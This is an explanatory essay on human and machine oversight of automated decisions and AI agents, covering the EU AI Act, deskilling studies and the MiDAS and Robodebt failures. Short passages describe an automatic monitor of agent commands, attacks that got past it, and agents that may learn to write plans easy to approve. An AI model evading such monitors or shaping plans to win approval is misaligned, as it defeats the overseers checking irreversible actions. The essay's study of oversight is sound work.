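Interrupting an agent prevents harm only if someone is watching and the damage takes time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and a user who steps away during one can't interrupt it. Most mistakes can be corrected afterward, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. A person or a machine has to check those irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

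### Laws that require a person

Many laws and policies deal with the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. The best known is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and intervene. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

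These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the main list of high-risk uses, after the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight requirements did not change. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

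The students in Skitka's first experiment already had most of what Article 14 calls for. They knew the aid could be wrong, had accurate gauges to check it against, and were free to ignore it. They still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The power to override a system is therefore weak evidence that anyone will use it. The Act's reference to automation bias has better support, because teaching students about the bias led them to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions.

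Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The failure of Skitka's two-person crews is a reason for caution, but it doesn't test this rule directly because the crews worked side by side. Two people who don't know each other's answers can't rely on each other in the same way, although both can still rely on the machine.

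Ben Green, a technology-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such rules in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and that they shift the blame for bad results from the officials and companies who chose the algorithm to the employee who uses it.

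Green wanted agencies to show first that an algorithm was suitable for the decision, and then that the proposed human oversight worked. The public would review the evidence for both before an agency could use the system. The planted-command study supports his doubts about reviewers, but it also shows that his test is practical. Anthropic measured its reviewers with one false request per person, and a lender or government agency could do much the same.

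When a legal duty depends on whether a person is involved, companies also have an incentive to involve someone just for show. EU data-protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might hope to escape the restriction by having an employee sign off on each credit score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, ruling that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This test depends on what determines the result, and so should the distinction between automating and supporting a decision.

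### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest way to relieve tired reviewers is to ask them less often. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety research from a meeting in Singapore, say agent developers are moving towards this. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Agents can also finish a whole task and present all the changes together.

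Asking for approval less often leaves more time for each request. A user who spends five seconds on each of 120 commands could instead spend five minutes on the plan and five on the finished work. Fewer requests also give an attacker fewer chances to wear the reviewer down. Bengio and colleagues take this risk seriously because researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

But a plan describes only what the agent proposes to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. A sound plan can include a step such as "remove old files" that goes badly wrong if the agent picks the wrong files. Reviewing the finished work would reveal the mistake, but too late if nobody can restore the files. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents trained on users' approvals may learn to write plans that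 are easy to skim and approve.

### An independent judgment first

Reviewers can't simply adopt the machine's answer if they write down their own before seeing it. Their written answers also give the company a record it can later use to compare the reviewers with the machine, much as Ackoff wanted companies to record their forecasts.

The evidence that this improves results is mixed. In the trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. The method also takes time, because the person has to do the work the machine was supposed to save. That may be acceptable for a five-minute credit decision, but not for a program that would take an employee two days to write. A company could require it for a random one in 20 cases, which would keep reviewers in practice and take much less time. It might still be unpopular,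 since Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

### Planted errors

A company can also routinely plant known errors among the real proposals, as Anthropic did once. If a reviewer starts missing them, the company can give that person a break or move them to other work. Planted errors may also keep people alert. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, seeing the aid fail affected people's behaviour more strongly than seeing it work.

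Planting errors also gives reviewers a reason to read carefully. In the earlier example, only one proposal in 500 was wrong, so an employee could skim for days without anyone noticing. If the company plants one error a day, skimming soon shows up in the employee's record. But measuring a reviewer's catch rate accurately takes a while. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

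Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones and catch only those. A clearly dangerous command is easy to plant, but an error as inconspicuous as the one in Ackoff's inventory case is much harder to imitate. Because planting errors is a way of monitoring employees, Mitchell and colleagues worry that managers will use the results to judge performance in general.

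### Machine review

An automatic check doesn't get tired and costs little to run on every action, and its designers can control what it sees. In the version Anthropic described in its earlier post, the checking model read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not talk it into approving something. Human reviewers usually do read the explanation and may find it persuasive.

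In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might have written "clean up" without meaning that the agent could permanently delete earlier work. Only the user knows for certain what they meant, which is a good reason to pass doubtful cases to a person. The check is also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. When the research company Apollo tried commands designed to get past it, 12% succeeded at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

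People and machines can also divide the work, with an automated check selecting the actions a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and the check performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier tests, catching 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly stopping 0.4% of harmless ones. It would stop about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 57 would find something wrong in almost a third of them, compared with 1 in 500 if they reviewed every action. As shown earlier, reviewers add most where errors are common, and they are also less tempted to stop reading.

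That leaves three dangerous actions among the 9,943 that the check let through. Someone who reviewed 500 of these at random would have only about a one in seven chance of finding any of the three. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to measure how often an automatic reviewer fails. The company would learn more by planting dangerous commands for the reviewer to find, and the same is true with human reviewers.

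## Did people lose the skill to decide without the machine?

A company can test its reviewers by planting errors, but reviewers who can't do the work themselves may miss an error however carefully they look. Suppose software calculates the yearly tax deductions for a company's machines. An accountant who used to calculate them by hand has lost a skill if she no longer can, while a colleague who joined after the software arrived may never have learned it. Perhaps neither of them needs the skill if the software is reliable and nobody has to check it.

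Researchers use "deskilling" for both losing a skill and never learning it, but the two require different evidence. Researchers would have to test the same person before and after years of using the software to show that the older accountant lost a skill, and compare people who learned the job with and without it to show that the younger one never learned the skill. Whether anyone needs the skill depends on what the job still requires. Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* gave the idea another meaning, in which employers split skilled work into simple pieces so that they can hire cheaper workers, which can happen even if no worker forgets anything.

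### Technology dominance

Large accounting firms praised expert systems in the 1980s as a way to share expertise and save on labour, but a decade later they had nearly given up on them. In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why, and to predict how such systems would affect the skills of professionals who did use them.

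The theory starts with reliance, which means letting a system's reasoning and output influence your own decision. Beginners rely on a system because they have no other practical way to do the task. Experienced people rely on one only if the task is hard enough to make help worthwhile, they are familiar with the system, and it approaches the problem much as they would. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reports good support for this part of the theory, including from a study of more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments.

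Arnold and Sutton expected the effects to depend on the user. An expert can treat the system as an "electronic colleague" and weigh its advice, which should improve the decision. A beginner may enter the wrong information and can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. They predicted that people who kept using a system would eventually lose skill or fail to gain it, and that a profession that relied on such systems would add to its knowledge more slowly. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) point out in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* that a loss of skill would also increase reliance. If juniors never become experts, a firm eventually has only inexperienced users, who have little choice but to do what the system recommends.

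In the 2022 extension, Sutton and colleagues try to explain how people lose the skill. They argue that beginners put their effort into completing the system's steps and little into the decision, then mistake finishing quickly for knowing how to decide. A restrictive system, which dictates the steps, makes this worse. Experts risk losing their skill when a system lets them leave decisions to it for long periods, or doesn't show how it reached a recommendation.

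Some of the support for this is shaky. The extension cites a 2011 article on the "Google effect", by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, for the claim that the part of the brain that stores memories is shrinking. That article reported experiments on what people remember when they expect to be able to look it up, and involved no brain scans. A later project repeated 21 prominent social-science experiments, including one from the article, and failed to reproduce that one's result. The prediction about whole professions is also very hard to test, because nobody has a good way to tell when a field's knowledge has stagnated. The extension acknowledges that designing new systems could advance a profession's knowledge.

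### What auditors knew without their systems

Since the 1990s, large audit firms have given their auditors software that guides them through checking a company's accounts. In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) asked auditors from three large international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without using their firm's software. Auditors whose firm's software gave little decision support listed more relevant risks than those whose software gave a lot.

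The theory predicts this result, but the researchers did not assign auditors to firms at random. With only three firms, a difference in recruitment or training could explain it. The test may also have favoured people who were used to working without prompts. An auditor who normally picks risks from a list may recognise an important one immediately but have trouble recalling it without the list. Dowling and colleagues called their study exploratory.

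A short experiment by McCall, Arnold and Sutton, also published in 2008, comes closer to isolating the cause. As Sutton and colleagues describe it, one group learned management accounting with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another searched through printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects during training. Several weeks later, when both groups took a test without any materials, the group that had used the system remembered significantly less and performed worse. Judged only by the projects, the system would have seemed to help them learn.

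Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, interviewed 19 senior auditors in three offices and analysed the transcripts with text-analysis software. Longer use of decision aids and greater dependence on them were associated with less knowledge of both facts and how to do the work. Axelsen did not test the auditors, so the results depend on how the auditors described their own knowledge. They also said that juniors rising through the firm knew less than juniors used to, but experienced people in many professions say this, whether or not computers are involved.

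Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, used internal documents and interviews to study how auditors at one of the four largest firms reacted to a new system. According to Sutton and colleagues, juniors thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the system made tasks so easy, while more experienced auditors doubted that the juniors could manage without it. In a 2020 study by Stensjö, by contrast, junior auditors admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

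### Studies that found no loss, or found learning

Some researchers found no deskilling. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Sayed in which employees did not lose skills when their companies introduced software linking their main business processes. Orellana found that people came to know less about the task but more about the system, and that their knowledge of the system then became the main factor in how well they performed. Trading task knowledge for system knowledge is fair as long as the company keeps the system. A study of government offices found that jobs involving more computer use demanded more technical skill and, surprisingly, more social skill.

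Researchers have also tried to build systems that teach people while they work, usually by adding explanations. Sutton and colleagues report that these explanations produced modest gains in knowledge at best and sometimes none. Other designs looked more promising. When the screen grouped information the way experts do, beginners came to organise their own knowledge more like experts. Combining this layout with explanations that appeared automatically and suited each user's level produced a significant improvement. In another project, insolvency staff with one to three years' experience worked through 12 re-enacted real cases and afterwards better understood how such decisions are made. These studies don't show that people became experts, but they suggest that how much people learn depends partly on the system's design.

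### The firm that dropped its software

A European accounting firm lost a skill without knowing it, then had to relearn it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the firm the pseudonym AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units did the accounts of other companies, including energy companies that owned a lot of expensive equipment.

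Part of this work was fixed-asset accounting, which means spreading the cost of assets such as machines and buildings over the years a company uses them. It was unusually difficult in Finland because a company could spread the cost one way in its accounts and another way for tax. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. In its accounts, the company deducts €10,000 a year for ten years. For tax, it deducts 25% of the remaining value each year, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years it has deducted €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 for tax. Someone has to track the €23,750 difference, and a similar one for every other machine. Otherwise the figures stop matching, and the cause becomes harder to trace every year.

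AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought specialised software. An accountant entered what an item had cost and how to spread the cost, and the software did the rest, producing a report that looked just like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. One experienced accountant, whom the researchers call Sue, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

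In 2015 managers decided to move all accounting to a single system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some to be added but couldn't specify everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the firm left out one feature as a luxury, but it turned out to record the differences between the accounts and the tax return.

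The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Nobody recorded the differences, and some months later clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules had resigned soon after the firm decided to drop the software. AccComp had to hire consultants from the company that made the software to trace the errors and produce correct reports. When the head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

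Sue could do the work before 2008 but had lost much of that ability. Her colleague Amy joined around the time the software arrived and had never learned the difficult parts. Both needed the same training, but only Sue had lost skill.

Relearning took a long time. The accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, and used the software's stored records to work out how it had made its calculations. They solved practice cases together and wrote instructions for later use. AccComp also made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving.

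### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal loop. The accountants had a burdensome task, and they could make it easier by getting better at it or by leaving it to the software. Getting better took years, while the software helped at once. Because it worked so well, they relied on it more and came to assume that everything was in order. They then stopped paying attention to the work in ways that would have kept up their skill:

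| What the accountants needed to do | What the software did | What they did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand each step of the calculation | Did the calculation and offered an explanation | Rarely opened the explanation |
| Keep up with changes in tax law | Applied the changes after each update | Stopped paying close attention in training |
| Check the finished reports | Produced reports ready to send | Sent them without further checks |

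As their skill declined, doing the work by hand would have become harder, giving them more reason to rely on the software. Managers were in a similar loop, since the unit could do more work with the same staff and they saw no need to enforce training. They sent one accountant to outside courses and only encouraged the others to go.

The managers could hardly have noticed the problem from the unit's results, which were improving, and nobody tested whether the accountants could do the work themselves. The software made the reports more accurate, and the tax office, which used to ask questions regularly, now seldom did. When it did, one accountant copied the software's suggested answer into the reply. The explanations were meant to keep people informed, but they may have helped to hide the loss, because the accountants felt reassured that they could look things up if they needed to.

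The study has clear limits. The researchers interviewed only four employees who had experienced the loss, and they relied on people's memories of how skilled they had once been. They built their loop to fit this one firm. Other accountants who were shown the loop found it useful, which makes it more plausible but doesn't test it. Lost skill was also only part of AccComp's trouble. Even a highly skilled team would have had much more work after the change, because the new system did less.

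### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, as part of a trial. Examinations were then randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

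Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it was probably more than chance. It remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

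But the study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and other things changed between the two. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, 74% more than before. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the additional patients may have been healthier. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found unaided a few months earlier. If the AI normally helps, something other than lost skill may have been lowering the detection rate. But the figures would be the same if the doctors had become worse at searching and the AI made up for about half of the loss.

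Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have changed a habit, for example by waiting for the AI's marker to draw their attention when there was none. Patients would be no better off, but doctors could probably correct a habit faster than rebuild a skill. Hospitals could find out which it was by withdrawing the AI for some weeks and seeing whether detection recovered. A stronger test of the cause would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then have all the doctors examine the same recordings without it.

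### Learning to program with AI

Researchers have run proper experiments on learning, because they can randomly assign who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks that required a programming library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

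Those who had used the AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so they learned less without clearly saving any time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. The research came from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

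How people used the AI seemed to matter. Engineers who had it write all the code did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable and would have learned more anyway. The study measured knowledge only once, soon after a short session, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up after a month of using the library at work.

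An earlier experiment found no such harm. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught basic programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, half of whom could have an AI model write code for them. Those with AI completed more exercises and, a week later, did slightly better on a test taken without AI, though the difference could have been due to chance. The course design may explain why they did not fall behind, since learners had to modify code by hand after every exercise in which the AI could write the code, and so couldn't leave all the work to it.

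Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an AI tool's design in mathematics lessons for nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Pupils with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer did 127% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and about as well as them on the exam.

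Learning at work is harder to protect, because an employer wants the answer. For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about how audit firms were handling this. The interviewees said that firms limited AI tools to narrow tasks, trained junior staff and generally let auditors decide whether to use the tools. Half of them were partners, who had an interest in describing the firms' approach favourably, and nobody tested the juniors. The paper also cites research by Samiolo and colleagues suggesting that auditors learn judgment from simple tasks, which firms tend to automate first, and need that experience to use AI well on harder ones.

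### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill does no harm in most cases. Few people who drive automatic cars need to know how to change gear by hand, and they can spend the practice time on something more useful. Some people argue that losing a skill matters only if a person must still judge the machine's output or take over when it fails. On this view, the accountants at AccComp would have been right to forget fixed-asset accounting if the firm had kept the software and stopped holding them responsible for its reports. Their team leader partly agreed. He told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that profit margins were so thin that "automation is the way to go", but he also said he could never undervalue know-how.

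The argument is sound, but it leaves out the skill needed to choose a system and decide when to replace it. Much of AccComp's trouble came from lacking that skill. Its software was working, and the accountants had found no serious errors in its reports. The firm removed it, and the people who depended on it couldn't explain what its replacement would need to do.

Judging a machine's output also usually takes less skill than producing it. An accountant who knows that the accounts and the tax return will differ can check that someone has recorded the difference without being able to calculate it. Ackoff found the inventory error with about that much knowledge. As a system makes fewer mistakes, keeping every reviewer fully skilled becomes harder to justify.

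How much skill people need in order to take over depends on how much warning they get. Pilots may have only seconds. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could still have flown, and all 228 people on board died. Accountants can usually take weeks. A company can think of regular practice as insurance, worth paying for if it costs less than

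p × L

where p is the chance each year that staff will have to work without the system, and L is the additional cost if they are out of practice. If the chance is 10% and relearning would take 1,500 hours of work, the company should spend up to 150 hours a year on practice. For an airline, L includes people's lives and there is no time to relearn anything, so pilots should practise even if p is tiny.

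AccComp chose when to remove its software, so it could have trained its staff just before the change and saved most of the cost of yearly practice, but only if it knew they had lost the skill. Today a firm in its position could also have another AI model take over the work or teach the staff, which makes L smaller. That helps less if the same fault affects both models, or if nobody realises that part of the work is missing, as happened with the tax differences.

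A firm can easily test what its staff can still do. Once a year, an accountant could prepare one client's fixed-asset report by hand and compare it with the software's version. At AccComp, the differences between the accounts and the tax return were missing from the balance sheets for up to two years. This test would probably have revealed the gap in skills in an afternoon, while the old software was still running.

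## What happened when a wrong rule ran without effective review?

AccComp's software was nearly always right, so relying on it did little harm until the firm took it away. In three other cases the rule was wrong, or became wrong once enough people used it. American pension funds were following such a rule when the stock market crashed in October 1987. Michigan used one to accuse unemployed people of fraud from 2013 to 2015, and Australia used one to bill welfare recipients for debts from 2015 to 2019.

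### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was meant to let a large investor gain from a rising stock market while limiting its losses in a falling one. A computer model calculated how much the investor should hold in stocks and cash at each level of the market. Under the model, the investor would sell stocks as prices fell and buy them as prices rose. Without portfolio insurance, a fund's managers had to judge when to get out, or buy put options, contracts that let them sell at a price fixed in advance.

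The formulas varied, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose a fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $80 million. Its rule, in millions of dollars, is

stocks = 3 × (value of the fund − 80)

The fund therefore starts with $60 million in stocks and $40 million in cash. If stocks fall by 10%, its stocks are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. The rule now allows only 3 × $14 million = $42 million in stocks, so the fund sells $12 million, or 22% of its stocks. The typical model also required selling more than 20% after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash.

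This works only if somebody will buy the stocks at about the current price. If the fund can't sell, and stocks fall another 10% while it waits, it will have to sell $22.8 million instead of $12 million. If they fall by more than a third before it sells anything, it will end up with less than $80 million.

One fund could safely assume it would find buyers. But suppose there are 1,000 such funds. If each decides independently whether to buy or sell $12 million, most of the trades cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 12 × √1,000, or $380 million. If they all follow the rule, they have $12 billion to sell, about 30 times as much. Bowman's production rule helped a factory by making one manager's decisions more consistent. But in a market, disagreement among investors is useful because some want to buy when others want to sell.

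Portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of stocks by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. Some pension funds had bought more stocks because they expected the insurance to get them out of the market in time. Between 14 and 16 October, bad trade figures and a bill to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers set off a fall of about 10% in stock prices. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. The remaining $8 billion was roughly the value of all the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange on Wednesday the 14th. Over the weekend, one fund's adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday.

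Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, and treated the futures market as a separate pool of buyers. But other traders profited from gaps between the two markets by buying cheap futures and selling stocks, which spread the selling to the stock market. Some traders also realised that the insurers would have to sell, and sold first. On Monday, 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and the main index future fell 29%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and almost $2 billion of stocks, a small fraction of the amount their formulas required.

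In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the task force's staff blames the firms that offered portfolio insurance for selling it to too many investors. A manager checking one fund's calculation would have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, someone had to add up all the funds' planned sales and compare the total with what buyers could absorb. Even a manager who saw the danger had a reason to sell before everyone else did.

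The fault became obvious within days, and the task force reported in January 1988. It recommended trading halts, systems to monitor trading across the linked markets, and a single agency to coordinate their regulation. These changes to the market's rules did not penalise the firms that had designed or sold the strategy.

### How much of the crash did it cause?

The task force thought bad news had started the fall, and that portfolio insurers, a few mutual funds and the traders who anticipated their sales had made it far worse. But CFTC (1988), a report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, argued that a spiral of selling between futures and stocks could explain at most a limited, short-term adjustment. It described the spiral as a result of the general fall in prices, not its cause. The regulator had an interest in this conclusion, since the task force's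 explanation put a market it supervised at the centre of the crash.

A trading halt on the Tuesday came close to an experiment on the effect of the insurers' selling. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange that traded the main index future suspended trading, which stopped most portfolio insurers from selling. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When the exchange reopened, the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also removed the very low futures prices that had been scaring off potential stock buyers, so the insurers' absence may explain only part of the rebound.

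Two other facts support the doubters. London's market had fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The Dow fell from about 2,500 to 1,738, then settled between 1,900 and 2,000 late in the year, so about 70% of the fall lasted. If forced selling had been the only cause, investors looking for bargains should have pushed prices most of the way back up. The rule probably made the fall much faster and somewhat deeper, but stocks would have lost a good deal of their value even without it.

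### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Agency staff had previously made these decisions.

A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in its 2019 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. Its description came from people who were suing over the system, and the court had to accept their account as true at that stage of the case. When an employer's records did not match what a person had reported, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically found that they had committed fraud. Many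 questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

The system also spread a person's wages evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who worked for the first five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could seem to have hidden earnings in the other eight. MiDAS could therefore wrongly detect a mismatch, then treat the person's failure to respond as proof of dishonesty. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, so a person could be billed $25,000 over $5,000 of disputed benefits.

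The first sign of trouble was the number of appeals. The backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges had sided with the agency in only 21% of the cases that did not involve fraud. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and promised that employees would double-check the system's results.

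The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review in December 2016 found 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong. Michigan congressman Sander Levin, quoted by Michigan Public (2016), called the use of a fully automated system for so long "completely reckless" and demanded a review of every case. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was working through about 28,000 fraud cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

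Robert Charette gave fuller totals in a 2018 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. The agency had found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and in 44% of another 22,589 that involved an employee. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to reforms in 2017 and in 2022, nine years after MiDAS began, paid $20 million to settle a class action.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's method was inaccurate and unlawful.

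The law based each payment on what a person had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only employers' totals for what they had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total equally among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported, and the person could not show that it was wrong, the department treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded money back.

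Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income, so she is entitled to the full $500 each time. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights as $1,000 each. On that income she would have been entitled to only

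500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

The system therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. It may add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $6,435. Averaging gives the right answer if people earn the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or varies.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to investigate. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for details of each payment. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the person agreed that it matched what they had earned.

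Robodebt targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years to work through at the old pace. It saved labour by making recipients find the evidence. Some had to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people got in touch, so the department could have expected to settle most cases by averaging income.

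Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and said falsely that the government would not change how it assessed income.

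By late 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that". In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law. The department stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, five years after the first warning and two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful in part.

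By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Robodebt also failed to save money. The inquiry estimated that it cost the government $565 million overall, according to *Robodebt*, a web page by the Australian Greens political party.

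Whether officials had acted corruptly remained unsettled until the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that two had. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who was Minister for Social Services when Cabinet approved the scheme. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because criminal courts could not use important admissions that witnesses had made to the investigation.

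### Would a reviewer have caught the error?

Robodebt's faulty rule was in use before the department removed people from the process. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which employees handled the cases but used the tax figures to raise a debt if the person did not reply. This would have produced the same kind of false debt as the computer did later. Automation mainly increased the number of people affected. At the peak in 2017 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian Greens, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

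Adding an employee to approve each debt would therefore have done little good unless that person had also gone back to asking employers for payslips. Michigan's 44% error rate in cases involving an employee points the same way, although those cases may have differed from the ones the computer decided alone. Reviewers who get tired or trust a machine too much miss errors they could have seen, but in these cases even an alert reviewer needed information that was not in the file:

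| | What the rule wrongly assumed | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Portfolio insurance** | There would be enough buyers | The total that all the funds planned to sell |
| **Michigan** | A mismatch and no reply meant fraud | Weekly pay records and contact with the person |
| **Robodebt** | People earned the same every fortnight | Payslips for each fortnight |

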